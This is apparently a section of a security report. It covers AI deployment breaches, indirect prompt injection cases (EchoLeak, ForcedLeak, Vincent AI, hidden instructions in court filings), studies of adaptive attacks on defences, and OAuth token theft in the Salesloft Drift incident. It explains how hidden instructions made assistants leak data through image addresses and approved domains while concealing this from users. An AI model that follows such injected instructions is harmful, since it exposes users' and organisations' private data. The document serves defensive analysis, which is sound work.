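Automated scanners often miss the flaw because Anna's second request uses a valid login and gets a normal reply with no error. To detect the flaw, a scanner would need data showing that record 5002 belongs to Ben. A human tester can find it by creating two accounts and trying to open one account's records while logged in to the other.

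CodeWall also reports a missing permission check in Lilli. Its agent used this flaw together with the SQL injection to read individual employees' search histories. DHInsights adds that the agent went through user numbers in turn, which CodeWall's post doesn't mention. The missing check probably made little difference to the total exposure. If the agent could already read the whole database, it could have found the searches there, and a check in the web server wouldn't stop someone who can send commands directly to the database.

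### What an AI system adds to an old flaw

These flaws are older than chatbots, but an AI system can change what an intruder finds. The most obvious difference is free text, which can contain anything a customer mentions, whereas a booking form records set details such as a name, an address and a date. When some callers to Sears Home Services failed to hang up, the system kept recording for up to four hours, including talk unrelated to appliances. According to CodeWall, the chats at McKinsey covered strategy, mergers and client work.

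Free text is also hard to sort after a leak. A company can tell from the column headings what a table of addresses contains, but someone has to read or search a conversation to find out whom it mentions. Serviceaide needed an outside firm and about four months to work out which patients' health information its database held, though it hasn't disclosed how much of that was free text. Call centres recorded customers long before they used AI, but an assistant that can take millions of calls and chats produces many more recordings and transcripts.

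Assistants also work better when they can draw on more documents, which gives organizations a reason to pool files they used to keep apart. In Utah Business' *Filevine unveils new groundbreaking AI legal assistant* (2025), Filevine promises that lawyers can chat with all their case data, including medical and insurance records, e-mails, and billing and settlement histories. No evidence links this assistant to the leak of the storage token. But a product that answers questions across all of a firm's cases needs some component with access to all of them, and a flaw in that component could expose every client's files.

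Pooling often also involves copying. Many assistants split documents into short passages, store them in a searchable database and give the model the ones that best match a question. CodeWall says it could reach 3.68 million passages in Lilli. If that is right, storing the original files separately protected less than the person close to McKinsey suggested, because much of the text may have been readable in the passages. McKinsey's statement doesn't address the passages. A secure design would apply each document's permissions to its passages and check those permissions before the model receives any text. Instructing the model not to reveal restricted text is no substitute, because the model would already have received it.

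An intruder who gets into a database may also be able to change an assistant's instructions. Lilli stored its system prompts, which set out how it should answer and what it should refuse, in the same database as the chats. CodeWall claims that its agent could have rewritten them with a single command, though it doesn't report changing any. Such a change could have made the assistant slant its financial advice or slip confidential details into its answers, and consultants would have had little reason to suspect it. CodeWall argues that the change would leave no trace in the logs, but a database can record every change if its owner turns that feature on.

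Wharton's commentary attributes the retail and consulting exposures to "rushed or misconfigured AI deployments." There is good evidence of misconfiguration but little of haste. McKinsey is a large firm, and Lilli had been in use for more than two years when CodeWall found the flaw. Filevine was worth over a billion dollars, and nobody has established who built or ran the Sears databases. None of the four cases shows that small suppliers under pressure to launch make more of these mistakes, though they may well do so.

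### The earliest control that would have worked

In all four cases, a fairly easy measure at design or deployment would have prevented the breach. The measures in the table include secure defaults, which are settings that keep a system closed unless someone deliberately opens it, and threat modelling, which means working out how someone could abuse each part of a system before building it.

| Case | Earliest control | Later control | Existing rule or guidance |
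|---|---|---|---|
| Serviceaide | Secure default: the database refuses connections without a password | Inventory of services visible from the internet | HIPAA required an analysis of risks to patient data |
| Sears Home Services | Secure default: the database refuses connections without a password | Scans for exposed databases; deletion of old chats | The published accounts name none |
| Filevine | Threat modelling: the storage token never leaves the server | Login on the endpoint; inventory of test sites | US government guidance advised narrowly limited tokens |
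| McKinsey's Lilli | Secure default: every endpoint requires a login unless its developer makes an exception | Penetration test; a database account that can't change prompts | US government guidance advised securing the surrounding systems |

HIPAA is the only binding rule in the table, and regulators have enforced its risk analysis requirement after similar exposures. BankInfoSecurity's *Agentic AI Tech Firm Says Health Data Leak Affects 483,000* (2025) describes Vision Upright MRI, a small Californian imaging provider whose server left patients' scans open to the internet. Investigators found that it had never conducted a HIPAA risk analysis, and it agreed to pay $5,000. It is not public whether Serviceaide had done one. An analysis doesn't close a database by itself, but a competent one would have included checking where the patient data was and who could connect to it.

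The US government guidance dates from 2024 and is not legally binding. It came out after Lilli's launch but could have been applied during the two years of use that followed. The advice to give each program a narrowly limited token fits Filevine's case almost exactly. An endpoint that suggests folders may need to read folder names, but it doesn't need administrator rights over a law firm's files. Threat modelling would have gone further by prompting developers to ask why a visitor's browser should receive any storage token at all.

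A penetration test before launch might have found the flaws at Filevine and McKinsey, but Price says that McKinsey's own tools and outside testers missed Lilli's flaw for more than two years, and Filevine says that it regularly runs penetration tests and vulnerability assessments. These cases can't show how often testing fails, because a flaw that a tester finds and a developer fixes never becomes a public case. They do show why requiring a login on every endpoint from the start is more dependable than relying on testers to find the 22 that lacked one.

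Testers also examine only what the organization asks them to. A half-finished site for one law firm could easily be missing from the list, so the organization has to inventory its exposed services before the test. An inventory would also have helped Serviceaide, whose database stayed open for nearly seven weeks, and whoever ran the Sears databases, since an outside scan can detect an open database within hours or days.

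Certificates have a similar limit, because a certificate for one product does not establish that a company's other software is secure. On 30 October 2025, three days after the researcher reported the token, Utah Business (2025) carried Filevine's announcement that it had obtained authorization under FedRAMP, a US government security program for cloud services. The authorization was for the company's electronic signature product, the first in its range to receive it.

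Deleting old conversations would have reduced these exposures, though it would not have prevented any of them. Fowler, who discovered the Sears databases, recommends in *Lessons From A Chatbot Incident* giving stored data a fixed lifespan. If the business had deleted its files after 90 days, and the files were spread evenly over about two years, he would have found only about an eighth of them. Deletion also limits exposure when nobody knows about the flaw.

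Least privilege inside the database would have been the most useful way to limit the damage in the Lilli breach. The endpoint that saved searches only needed permission to add them. If its database account had been restricted to that, the injection would still have worked, but the agent could not have read the chats or changed the prompts. Wharton recommends integrity checks and a version history for prompts, which would help an organization notice and undo changes but not prevent them.

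### Whether these are failures of AI security

Many security specialists would not call these AI security failures. Rajat Rai, a security director at the Indian sports platform Dream11, told The Stack that the Lilli flaw "wasn't an AI vulnerability at its core". He described the open documentation, missing logins and SQL injection as classic application security failures in an AI system. Nobody fooled a model, stole one or corrupted its training data, and the repairs would be the same for an ordinary website.

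An older case supports him. BankInfoSecurity reports that Inmediata, a company that processes health data, exposed the records of 1.6 million patients on the web in 2019. It later paid $250,000 to the federal regulator, $1.4 million to settle with 33 states and $1.1 million to settle a class action. The leak affected more than three times as many patients as the Serviceaide exposure and came from much the same kind of mistake, yet BankInfoSecurity mentions no role for AI. An organization that saw such leaks as a new AI problem might buy prompt filters and leave its database open.

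The Serviceaide case also shows how easily a breach can be labelled an AI incident. AI Incident Database's *Serviceaide AI Platform Implicated in Health Data Exposure* attributes the leak to a database used in the company's "agentic AI infrastructure", and an automated classification on the same page lists AI as the main cause. Serviceaide's notice describes the company as a provider of IT support services and doesn't mention AI. The case probably fails the database's own test for an AI incident because, on the public facts, the same patients' data would have leaked if the company had sold no AI.

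The best reply comes from Rai, who pointed out that an intruder with write access to Lilli's prompts could have changed how it reasoned for every employee. His further claim that traditional security frameworks have no category for this goes too far, because protecting data from unauthorized changes, known as integrity, has always been a basic aim of security. Altering a bank's records can also do great damage. But altered prompts may be harder to detect, because slightly worse advice may never conflict with anything, whereas a wrong balance eventually fails to match another record.

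The reply is therefore strong for Lilli, weak for Serviceaide, and in between for the other two cases. Samantha's conversations existed because an AI system held them, but a password on the databases would have protected them just as it would any other file. At Filevine, the leaked token opened an ordinary file store. All four cases had a conventional cause that a conventional control would have removed.

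After a breach of an ordinary document store, a firm has to find out who read or altered the files. If the attacker could have changed an assistant's instructions, the firm must also compare them with a trusted copy and, if they differ, review the advice the assistant gave in the meantime. In its public statement, McKinsey addressed access to client data but not whether anyone had checked the prompts.

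## Instructions hidden in content that an AI system reads

When Carroll and Curry tried prompt injection on the McDonald's hiring bot, they typed their instructions into the chat themselves. An attacker with no access to a system can instead leave instructions in content it will read later, which security specialists call indirect prompt injection. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives a simple example. A recruiter asks a model whether each CV meets the requirements for a job. One applicant's CV contains a hidden instruction to approve it, and the model may follow it.

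E-mails, web pages, shared documents and malicious plug-ins can all carry hidden instructions. *Data Agents Under Attack* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adds databases, where an attacker can put instructions in a table cell or in the comment that describes a column. An agent that analyses the data has little information about where the text came from, and a supplier who plants instructions in an uploaded file may not need a login to the agent.

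### Why SQL injection has a fix and prompt injection does not

SQL injection, which CodeWall used against McKinsey's assistant Lilli, similarly works because the database treats a visitor's text as part of a command. Developers can prevent this with a parameterized query, in which the program sends the command with a blank in it and supplies the visitor's text separately as the value for the blank. The database interprets the command without using the value, so nothing a visitor types can change the command.

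A language model receives the operator's instructions, the user's question and any retrieved documents as a single sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), and it predicts the next token. Developers can put markers around the documents and train the model to ignore any instructions between them. But the markers are also tokens, and the training only makes the model less likely to follow the instructions they enclose. No part of the software enforces the boundary the way a database does when it receives a query's values separately from its commands.

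David C doubts that developers will ever eliminate prompt injection the way they can eliminate SQL injection. He compares the model to a "confused deputy", a program that an attacker tricks into using privileges the attacker lacks. Programmers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but he considers a model "inherently confusable". Designers should therefore assume that anyone whose text the model reads could use any of the model's tools.

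He also fears a repeat of what happened with SQL injection. Websites adopted databases long before most of them guarded against it, and it took a decade of leaks to establish safer defaults. Lilli shows that developers still miss places that need protection against it, nearly 30 years after it first appeared.

### How EchoLeak worked

An attacker could exploit EchoLeak just by sending an e-mail to an employee of a company that used Microsoft 365 Copilot. The assistant searched that employee's mail and files to answer questions. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reconstructs the attack from Aim Security's report.

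Microsoft's classifier scanned incoming text for instructions aimed at Copilot, but it missed the ones in this e-mail because they were worded like an ordinary business request to the recipient.

When the employee later asked Copilot a question, its search returned the e-mail and internal files, and their text went into the same prompt. The model followed the e-mail's instructions, picked out sensitive details from the files and added them to the end of a web address on the attacker's server. A request to that address would give the attacker the details, because whoever runs a server can see the full address of every request it receives. Microsoft had a filter that removed outside links from Copilot's answers, but it missed links written in a less common format.

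The researchers had Copilot use the address for an image, because the interface fetches images as soon as the answer appears, while a link needs someone to click on it. Microsoft allowed images only from approved domains, but these included a Microsoft Teams service that could be used to fetch other addresses, and this service passed the request on to the outside server. The e-mail also instructed Copilot not to mention the message, so the employee would have seen at most a broken image.

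Microsoft fixed EchoLeak on its own servers in May 2025, and nobody has documented a victim. Reddy and Gujral call it the first known case of prompt injection taking concrete data from a production system, but an earlier Copilot flaw came close. *Trust No AI* (2024) reports that a malicious e-mail could make the assistant collect data from the inbox and hide it in a link. The user had to click that link, and EchoLeak's main advance was to remove this step. Microsoft learned of the earlier flaw in February 2024 and fixed it in July.

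A similar flaw in ChatGPT, ShadowLeak, would have been even harder for a victim to notice. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes how a crafted e-mail could make ChatGPT's research agent, connected to a Gmail account, send private data to an outside address. The agent would send the data from OpenAI's servers, so the theft might leave no trace in the user's browser or on their company's computers. OpenAI fixed the flaw in August 2025. There is no public evidence of victims, but a company could not rule out such an attack just because its own logs showed nothing.

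### Private data, untrusted content and a way out

EchoLeak needed an assistant with access to private data, exposure to text that an attacker could control, and a way to send data out. Simon Willison, a software developer who helped coin the term "prompt injection", argued in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025) that any assistant with all three is vulnerable to data theft. Removing any one of them stops this kind of theft, because the attacker then has nothing to steal, no means of giving instructions or no way to collect the data.

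All three were present in Agentforce, Salesforce's platform for building agents that work with customer records. According to The Hacker News' *Salesforce Patches Critical ForcedLeak* (2025), the firm Noma Security reported the flaw in July 2025. An outsider could put instructions in the description field of a company's online enquiry form. When an employee later asked the agent to process the enquiry, the agent would also follow those instructions, looking up other customers' details and putting them into an image address.

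Salesforce, like Microsoft, allowed images to load only from approved domains. But one domain on its list had expired, so the researchers registered it for about $5 and received sales contacts' data in their server logs. Salesforce then recovered the domain and stopped its agents from sending output to addresses outside a trusted list. The Hacker News names no victim but advises customers to search their existing enquiries for suspicious text.

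*Screen takeover attack in vLex (legal AI acquired for $1B)*, by the security firm PromptArmor, describes an attack on Vincent AI, vLex's legal research assistant. A document contained a false witness quotation that included web page code, hidden in white text on a white page. When a user asked for all the quotations in the document, Vincent repeated the code, and the browser ran it as part of vLex's own page. A fake login screen then covered the chat and sent whatever the user typed to the attacker.

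PromptArmor also ran scripts in the user's browser through Vincent's answers. It says an attacker could next have attempted theft that needed no click from the user, but it does not report doing this itself. vLex fixed the flaws before PromptArmor published them, and PromptArmor names no victim. PromptArmor sells monitoring of AI vendors, so it benefits from attention to such findings.

| Case | Private data | Untrusted content | Way out | Known victim |
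|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | An employee's mail and files | An outsider's e-mail | Image fetched through a Microsoft service | None; Microsoft reported no exploitation |
| ForcedLeak | Customer records | An online enquiry form | Image at an expired domain | None named |
| Vincent AI | A password the user types | An uploaded document | A fake login screen | None named |

Vincent does not fit Willison's scheme well, because the password came from the user and the demonstrated attack would have worked even if the model had had no access to client files. An old control from web design would have prevented the attack: displaying the model's output as plain text unless the software has checked that any code in it is harmless.

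Hidden instructions also turn up outside research. *The Court Prompt Injection Was the Harmless One* (Lee and Wood, 2026) describes two cases. In July 2026, a man representing himself in Connecticut filed a motion with white text telling any AI model to agree with it. The judge noticed the text on a printout, and the court did not use AI on filings. Two months earlier, a Brazilian labour court found that two lawyers had hidden an instruction telling its AI system, Galileu, not to challenge their documents. Galileu flagged the passage before the model processed it, and the court fined the lawyers about $16,000.

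Both attempts failed, and they aimed to bias the system's reading of the content rather than to steal data. Such an attack needs neither private data nor a way to send data out, so a system that is safe from theft by Willison's test can still give its user a corrupted answer. The shortage of confirmed victims also fits the ROGUE-AI counts, in which injection dominated demonstrations but caused only two of 72 harmful incidents.

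### Defences that make the model harder to fool

Developers can train a model on examples of injected instructions so that it learns to ignore them and continue the user's task. A hospital or law firm that rents a finished model can't do this training. It can choose a model that resists injected instructions well, but it can't do much to improve that resistance.

At deployment, an organization can change the prompt. Spotlighting uses markers to separate trusted from untrusted text, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text so that the model reads it last. The organization can also put a filter in front of the model to remove or flag suspicious passages. Galileu's screening worked in Brazil, but Microsoft's classifier missed the EchoLeak e-mail. David C warns against filters that look for known phrases, because an attacker can always find another wording.

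These defences have done well in tests that use a fixed list of attacks, but such tests can mislead because a real attacker who fails can try something else. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences using attacks in which a program or a person writes a malicious text, observes how the defended system responds and revises the text. Some of the defences were designed against prompt injection and others against jailbreaks, in which users try to get a model to break its developer's rules.

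Most of the 12 defences had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. On a standard set of agent tasks, fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, while an automated search that adapted to the defence succeeded more than 95% of the time against both. In a separate contest with more than 500 participants, people found 265 successful attacks on Spotlighting and 178 on Prompt Sandwiching. Nasr and colleagues judged that none of the 12 defences was robust, including the three that relied on training.

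The researchers gave their attackers large computing budgets because they wanted to find out whether a defence could be broken at all, and they did not measure the cost. Many criminals would have less money, and few would be able to watch a victim's system respond, so the results don't predict how often a company using Spotlighting would suffer a breach. They show that a low success rate for fixed attacks is poor evidence that a defence is secure.

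### Limits on what a fooled model can do

Other defences restrict what happens when the model follows the wrong instructions. Most of these belong to the design stage.

One design separates the component that plans from the component that reads untrusted text. If a user asks an assistant to send Ben the delivery address in Anna's latest e-mail, a planning model receives only this request and writes the steps: open the e-mail, extract the address, send it to Ben. A second model, which has no tools, reads the e-mail and returns the address. If the e-mail also contains an instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger, the assistant doesn't forward it, because the plan has no such step and the second model can't add one. An attacker could still make the second model return a false address. The design also fails if the user asks the assistant to do whatever Anna's e-mail requests, because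 the plan must then depend on the untrusted text. David C credits Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich with one of the first major publications on preventing injection through design, in 2025.

Software can also track where each piece of data came from. It labels an e-mail as outside text and a contract as confidential, and carries the labels along as the assistant works. Before the assistant acts, ordinary code checks the labels against a set of rules. A rule against putting confidential text into an outside address would have stopped EchoLeak, even if the model had followed every hidden instruction. But once a model has read several documents together, the software can't determine which of them influenced its answer. To be safe, it has to apply the restrictions of all of them, which will block some legitimate work.

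David C describes a simpler rule, from a discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista, that a model's privileges should drop to those of the person whose text it is processing. Under this rule, Copilot would have lost access to internal files while reading an outsider's e-mail. Reddy and Gujral likewise propose keeping outside e-mail apart from internal documents in the prompt. This would have been the earliest effective control for EchoLeak, though it would have made the assistant less useful to an employee who wanted to compare a customer's e-mail with a contract.

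Stopping data from leaving is often less disruptive. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* describes an optional setting that limits web browsing to stored copies of pages, so that no live request leaves OpenAI's network. Ordinary code enforces the limit, so an attacker can't remove it by manipulating the model. But a hidden instruction can still distort an answer, and The Next Web's *OpenAI adds Lockdown Mode to ChatGPT to block data theft* quotes OpenAI's warning that data may still escape through connected apps or by new techniques. Users also lose many of the agent's functions.

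Lists of approved destinations have repeatedly had gaps because outsiders could receive data through destinations that seemed safe. EchoLeak used an approved service that forwarded requests, and ForcedLeak used an approved domain that nobody owned any longer. Willison (2026) describes further cases. Anthropic's Claude Cowork, an assistant for office tasks, could reach Anthropic's servers, so an attacker could have it upload a victim's files to the attacker's account there. Microsoft's Copilot Cowork could send messages to the user's inbox without approval, and images in those messages could leak data when the user opened them.

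User confirmation lets a person block a model's action, but it depends on that person reading each request, and many don't. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, approve 97% of requests for permission. Most of those requests are probably harmless, so Anthropic also commissioned an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, the experiment replaced the displayed text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

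The testers were working in a test environment, not on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful. Anthropic published the result to justify replacing most confirmations with auto mode, in which a classifier checks each action. The classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Still, the decline over a session suggests fatigue. Confirmation probably works better when a system asks rarely and only about important actions. Anthropic found that users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval, compared with 3% of individual requests.

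### How often attacks succeed

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public contest run by the company Gray Swan, in which 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts at indirect injection against 13 models, most of them from 2025. The 41 scenarios covered agents that use tools, write code or operate a computer through its screen. Participants controlled one piece of outside content, such as an e-mail or a file. To succeed, they generally had to make the agent take a specified harmful action and give the user no sign of it in its final reply.

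Participants succeeded 8,648 times, and every model was vulnerable. The attack success rate ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. More capable models were only slightly more resistant overall, and Gemini 2.5 Pro was the easiest to attack despite being highly capable.

These rates can't be compared directly with the much higher 95% that Nasr and colleagues found. Dziemian and colleagues divided successes by all attempts, including early failures, while Nasr and colleagues measured how often an attacker who could keep revising eventually succeeded. Even when few attempts succeed, a persistent attacker can still be likely to succeed eventually. If each attempt had an independent 0.5% chance of success, an attacker making 200 attempts would have about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. In the contest, successes kept rising roughly in proportion to attempts,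 so participants were not running out of attacks that worked.

Participants also had advantages that most real attackers lack. They could read the conversation before writing their text, knew which action to trigger and saw how the agent responded. For these reasons, Dziemian and colleagues describe their results as an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are in a single turn, not as an estimate of how often real attacks occur. Staff from several companies whose models were in the contest, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, co-wrote the paper. Gray Swan repeated the contest through August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), and has added a public bounty for attacks on agents as companies ship them.

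Newer models have scored better in a test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs in July 2026. The testers ran 72 injection scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 5.83% of attempts succeeded with a comparable automatic review and 19.03% without it, though OpenAI has since updated that review.

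Nearly all of Anthropic's result came from the models themselves rather than from auto mode. Without auto mode, attacks on the company's latest models succeeded 0.09% of the time on average, or about two times in 2,160 attempts if that average covers the three models named.

The test was also easier than an adaptive one because Trajectory Labs optimized the attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and did not revise them for the models it was testing. Even for attacks of this kind, zero successes in 720 independent attempts would be consistent with a true success rate of up to about 0.4%, and ten repetitions of the same scenario are not independent. The result is strong evidence that these models resist attacks developed on their predecessor, but weaker evidence that they would resist an attacker who studies them directly.

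Later that August, Willison reported a claim by the security researcher Johann Rehberger that an attack on Opus 5 in auto mode worked 80% of the time. Crosley's *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* gives the underlying results as three successes in five runs for the main version, three in five for a second version and four in five for a third. Willison later accepted a reader's objection that this was not a classic prompt injection, because the model never followed hidden instructions. The attack therefore doesn't contradict the result of zero in 720, but it does suggest that an agent can resist injection and still be harmed by the material it handles.

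Discussions of injection also cite a figure of 92%, which Help Net Security's *Enterprises are racing to secure agentic AI deployments* attributes to a Cisco test of attacks on eight openly available models. In that test, the attacker was the person chatting with the model over several turns, so the figure doesn't measure how often instructions hidden in a document would work.

### Better models or tighter limits

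Some developers think that better models and classifiers are solving the problem. Cat Wu of Anthropic said that the company had "pretty much mitigated every attack", and her colleague Thariq Shihipar wrote that its post about auto mode could have been called "defeating the lethal trifecta". Test results partly support this view. The best model in the Gray Swan contest failed once in 200 attempts, and Anthropic's newer models failed about once in a thousand in the Trajectory Labs test. The two tests differ too much to establish a trend, but within the same test, some developers' models did much better than others'. Since a model's capability is only weakly related to its resistance to these attacks, customers can't assume that a more powerful model will be safer.

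Willison wants independent confirmation before he accepts the claim. He objects partly to the standard of proof, holding that in security "99% is a failing grade". If a model makes random mistakes, reducing them from 1% to 0.1% prevents nine-tenths of the harm. But attackers do not choose inputs at random, and one who finds an attack that works can use it again, perhaps on every customer with the same model. Dziemian and colleagues found strategies that worked in 21 of their 41 scenarios and across several model families.

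Limits on where data can go have also failed often, which weakens the case for them. Microsoft, Salesforce and Anthropic all set such limits, and researchers got around each one. But these failures are easier to fix than a model's tendency to follow hidden instructions. If someone finds a forwarding service on an approved list, engineers can remove it and test that the route is closed. Developers can also train a model against a sentence that fooled it, but nobody can list all the other sentences that might work.

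Limits also help only if vendors apply them. Willison wrote in *The Summer of Johann* that many of the injection flaws Rehberger had reported remained unfixed in 2025 after 90 or 120 days.

Researchers have studied attacks on AI agents more than defences. *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (Hossain, Hossain and Ansari, 2026) reviewed 85 papers from 2023 to 2025 and found 3.9 about attacks for every one about defences. The ratio covers the security of AI agents in general, not just prompt injection, and the review is a preprint that was still under review at a journal. The ratio also doesn't measure the relative strength of attacks and defences, because one good defence could defeat the attacks in many papers.

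About 66% of the papers dealt with what goes into an agent, including injection and jailbreaks, while four papers (4.7%) dealt with its actions, such as the misuse of tools. An organization that expects the model to be fooled occasionally needs limits on the agent's actions, but researchers have studied these limits much less.

On the present evidence, an organization should not rely solely on a model's resistance to hidden instructions to protect data it must not lose. Anthropic says that auto mode does not eliminate risk and still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems. Resistance is still useful, because limits on outgoing data don't help a lawyer whose assistant has followed a hidden instruction about how to summarize a document. But a hospital that lets an assistant read both patients' files and e-mail from strangers needs software that stops the files from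 leaving its systems, whichever model it uses. If such a limit would make the assistant useless, David C advises considering whether the task is suitable for a language model at all.

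## Stolen access tokens and compromised suppliers

A hospital can stop its AI assistant from sending files out, but a thief with one of the assistant's access tokens can request files directly from the file store. AI suppliers often keep many such tokens on their own servers, where the hospital can't protect them. Software components that the product loads can access other tokens.

### How a token replaces a login

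An assistant that drafts replies needs access to mail, a sales chatbot needs customer records, and a coding agent needs code. Many of these products get that access through OAuth, a standard that lets a person give one program access to data in another without sharing a password. An administrator signs in to the platform that holds the data, often with a second proof of identity, and approves the connection. The platform then issues an access token, which the product sends with each request. It often also issues a refresh token, which the product exchanges for a new access token when the old one expires, so the product can work for months with nobody logged in.

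An ordinary token works for anyone who presents it. The platform doesn't require a password or a second proof of identity, because the administrator supplied both when approving the connection. Okta, a widely used login service, also checks the network address only at the first login and not when a program later uses a refresh token, according to its support page *OIDC application token refresh token request coming from outside authorized network*. A company that allows logins only from its own offices may therefore still accept token renewals from anywhere.

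The supplier of a popular AI product stores access tokens for many customers, so one break-in can expose all of their data. Customers add to the risk by granting access that never expires. Help Net Security's *Your AI agents can reach data no one approved* covers a mid-2026 survey by 1Password, a password-management company, of 1,000 security and engineering staff at large US firms. Among the developers, 40% gave agents access that continued after the task ended, and about a quarter wrote passwords or keys directly into scripts or configuration files. Of the developers who used agents, 33% said their company had had a breach or security incident tied to non-human accounts with too many permissions. Those accounts include ordinary scripts and services as well as AI agents. 1Password is building a product to manage the credentials such accounts use.

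### The Salesloft Drift thefts

Drift, owned by Salesloft, is an AI chat agent that companies put on their websites to talk to visitors. Many customers connected it to Salesforce, where they kept sales and support records. In August 2025, an intruder used Drift's access tokens to copy those records from one company after another.

The break-in had started months earlier, in Salesloft's account on GitHub, a service that stores code. Infosecurity Magazine's *Salesloft* quotes the company's update, which says the activity took place between March and June. The intruder downloaded code, added a guest user and set up workflows (automated jobs that run on GitHub). The intruder then got into Drift's Amazon Web Services (AWS) cloud environment and took the OAuth tokens for customers' connections.

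Help Net Security's *Salesloft Drift data breach* notes that Salesloft did not say how the intruder entered the GitHub account. CyberScoop's *Salesloft Drift security incident started with undetected GitHub access* adds that the company had not explained how the intruder got from GitHub to AWS, or why the tokens were in AWS. GitHub workflows often hold cloud credentials, so the intruder may have used those, but this is a guess. FINRA, which oversees US brokerage firms, published a *Cybersecurity Alert* with a different account, in which investigators believed that the tokens came from earlier phishing. Salesloft's account deserves more weight because Mandiant, Google's incident response firm, examined the company's systems. The intruder could still have used phishing to get into GitHub.

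*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) gives Google's account of the exports, which ran from about 8 to 18 August. The intruder counted each company's accounts, users, sales opportunities and support cases, exported large volumes of data, and then searched it for passwords, AWS keys and access tokens for the data platform Snowflake. Google concluded that the main aim was to harvest credentials. It found no flaw in Salesforce's core platform, which had accepted valid tokens.

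Cloudflare (2025), which sells network and security services, published an unusually detailed timeline of a breach of its Salesforce account. The intruder logged in late on 12 August and listed the types of record the account contained. Over the next two days, the intruder ran a first broad query on the support cases, studied how staff handled them and looked up the platform's limits on automated requests. On 17 August, the intruder used a bulk export to copy the text of the cases in 3 minutes and 22 seconds. The intruder deleted the export job 24 seconds later, but Cloudflare reconstructed it from other logs. In the stolen text, Cloudflare found 104 of its own access tokens, which customers had probably pasted in while asking for help. It replaced them all and saw no sign that anyone had misused them.

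Salesloft and Salesforce revoked Drift's tokens on 20 August, three days after that export. Cloudflare didn't learn that it was a victim until 23 August. Salesloft at first believed that only customers with a Salesforce connection were affected. But on 28 August, Google confirmed that the intruder had also taken tokens for the Drift Email connection and used them on 9 August to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Google revoked those tokens and advised customers to treat every token stored in Drift as potentially stolen. Salesloft took Drift offline in September. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *At least 700 organizations potentially impacted by hack of Atlanta tech firm* (2025) quotes Salesforce as saying that it had disabled all connections to Salesloft's products.

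The number 700 comes from Google, which told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 "potentially impacted organizations". FINRA's alert repeats the figure without "potentially". Nobody has published a count of confirmed victims, but many organizations have confirmed that they lost data, so the breach caused actual harm on a large scale. *Companies affected by the widespread Salesloft Drift OAuth token compromise* summarizes notices from 31 companies, at least a dozen of which sell security products or services. Security companies may be more willing than others to publish such notices, so the list isn't a fair sample. But it shows that being good at defending your own systems offers little protection when a supplier holds a working access token.

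As with the open databases, the cause was conventional, and no published account suggests that anyone manipulated the chatbot. In October 2025, attackers took Salesforce tokens from Gainsight, a supplier of customer management software, in much the same way.

### Victims in finance

One financial victim was OneDigital Investment Advisors, which advised on more than $151 billion of client assets and kept client data in Salesforce. According to PLANSPONSOR's *OneDigital Latest to Warn Clients of Salesforce Data Breach* (2026), an intruder may have copied the data of up to 28,414 people, including names and Social Security numbers. Salesforce warned the firm on 22 August 2025, but the Maine Attorney General (2026) lists the breach as discovered on 22 December and notices as sent on 8 April 2026. Clients whose data was taken in August waited almost eight months for a letter. The December date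 may be when the firm finished identifying whose data was in the records, but the filing entry includes no explanation for the gap.

OneDigital (2026) calls Salesloft its "former" provider in its letter to the state. BeyondMachines' *SpyCloud confirms data exposure in Salesloft Drift supply chain attack* reports that the security firm SpyCloud had also stopped being a customer of Salesloft and Drift, yet its Salesforce records were exposed. This suggests that at least one token still worked after the customer's contract ended. If so, revoking the token then would have prevented that customer's loss with almost no effort.

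FINRA also knew of several affected vendors that serve its member firms, though it didn't name them. A brokerage that didn't use Drift could still have had its details in a vendor's support tickets. In its notice, the tax software maker Avalara reported losing business contacts, case information and billing line items, but no payment data.

### The stolen token that failed

Drift was also used by Okta, and the intruder had a valid token for Okta's Salesforce account. The attempts to use it failed, which Okta's *The Salesloft incident* (2025) attributes to a rule that accepted connections only from approved network addresses.

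Okta is close to a control case for this attack. It had the same supplier, data platform and intruder as the victims, but its token worked only from certain addresses. Okta is only one company, and it sells identity products, so it has reason to publicize the result. It is still credible that the restriction stopped the intruder, because Cloudflare's logs show the intruder logging in from rented servers at AWS and another hosting company. A strict list of Drift's own addresses would have excluded those servers, but a looser rule that admitted anything hosted at AWS would have let in the ones there.

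Okta's *First Drift, now Gainsight* (2025) reports that the company's controls also protected it in the Gainsight theft. It explains that an address rule works only if the supplier declares which addresses its servers use, the data platform can reject requests from anywhere else, and the customer switches the rule on. Drift and Gainsight had both declared their addresses before the attacks, and Salesforce offered the setting, so any of their Salesforce customers could have done what Okta did. However, Okta describes the set-up as a significant effort and complains that many other platforms offer no such setting.

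The address rule alone might not have stopped the exports, because the intruder had been inside Drift's AWS environment, and requests sent from there might have come from an approved address. Running the exports from there would have been riskier for the intruder, since Salesloft could have noticed them.

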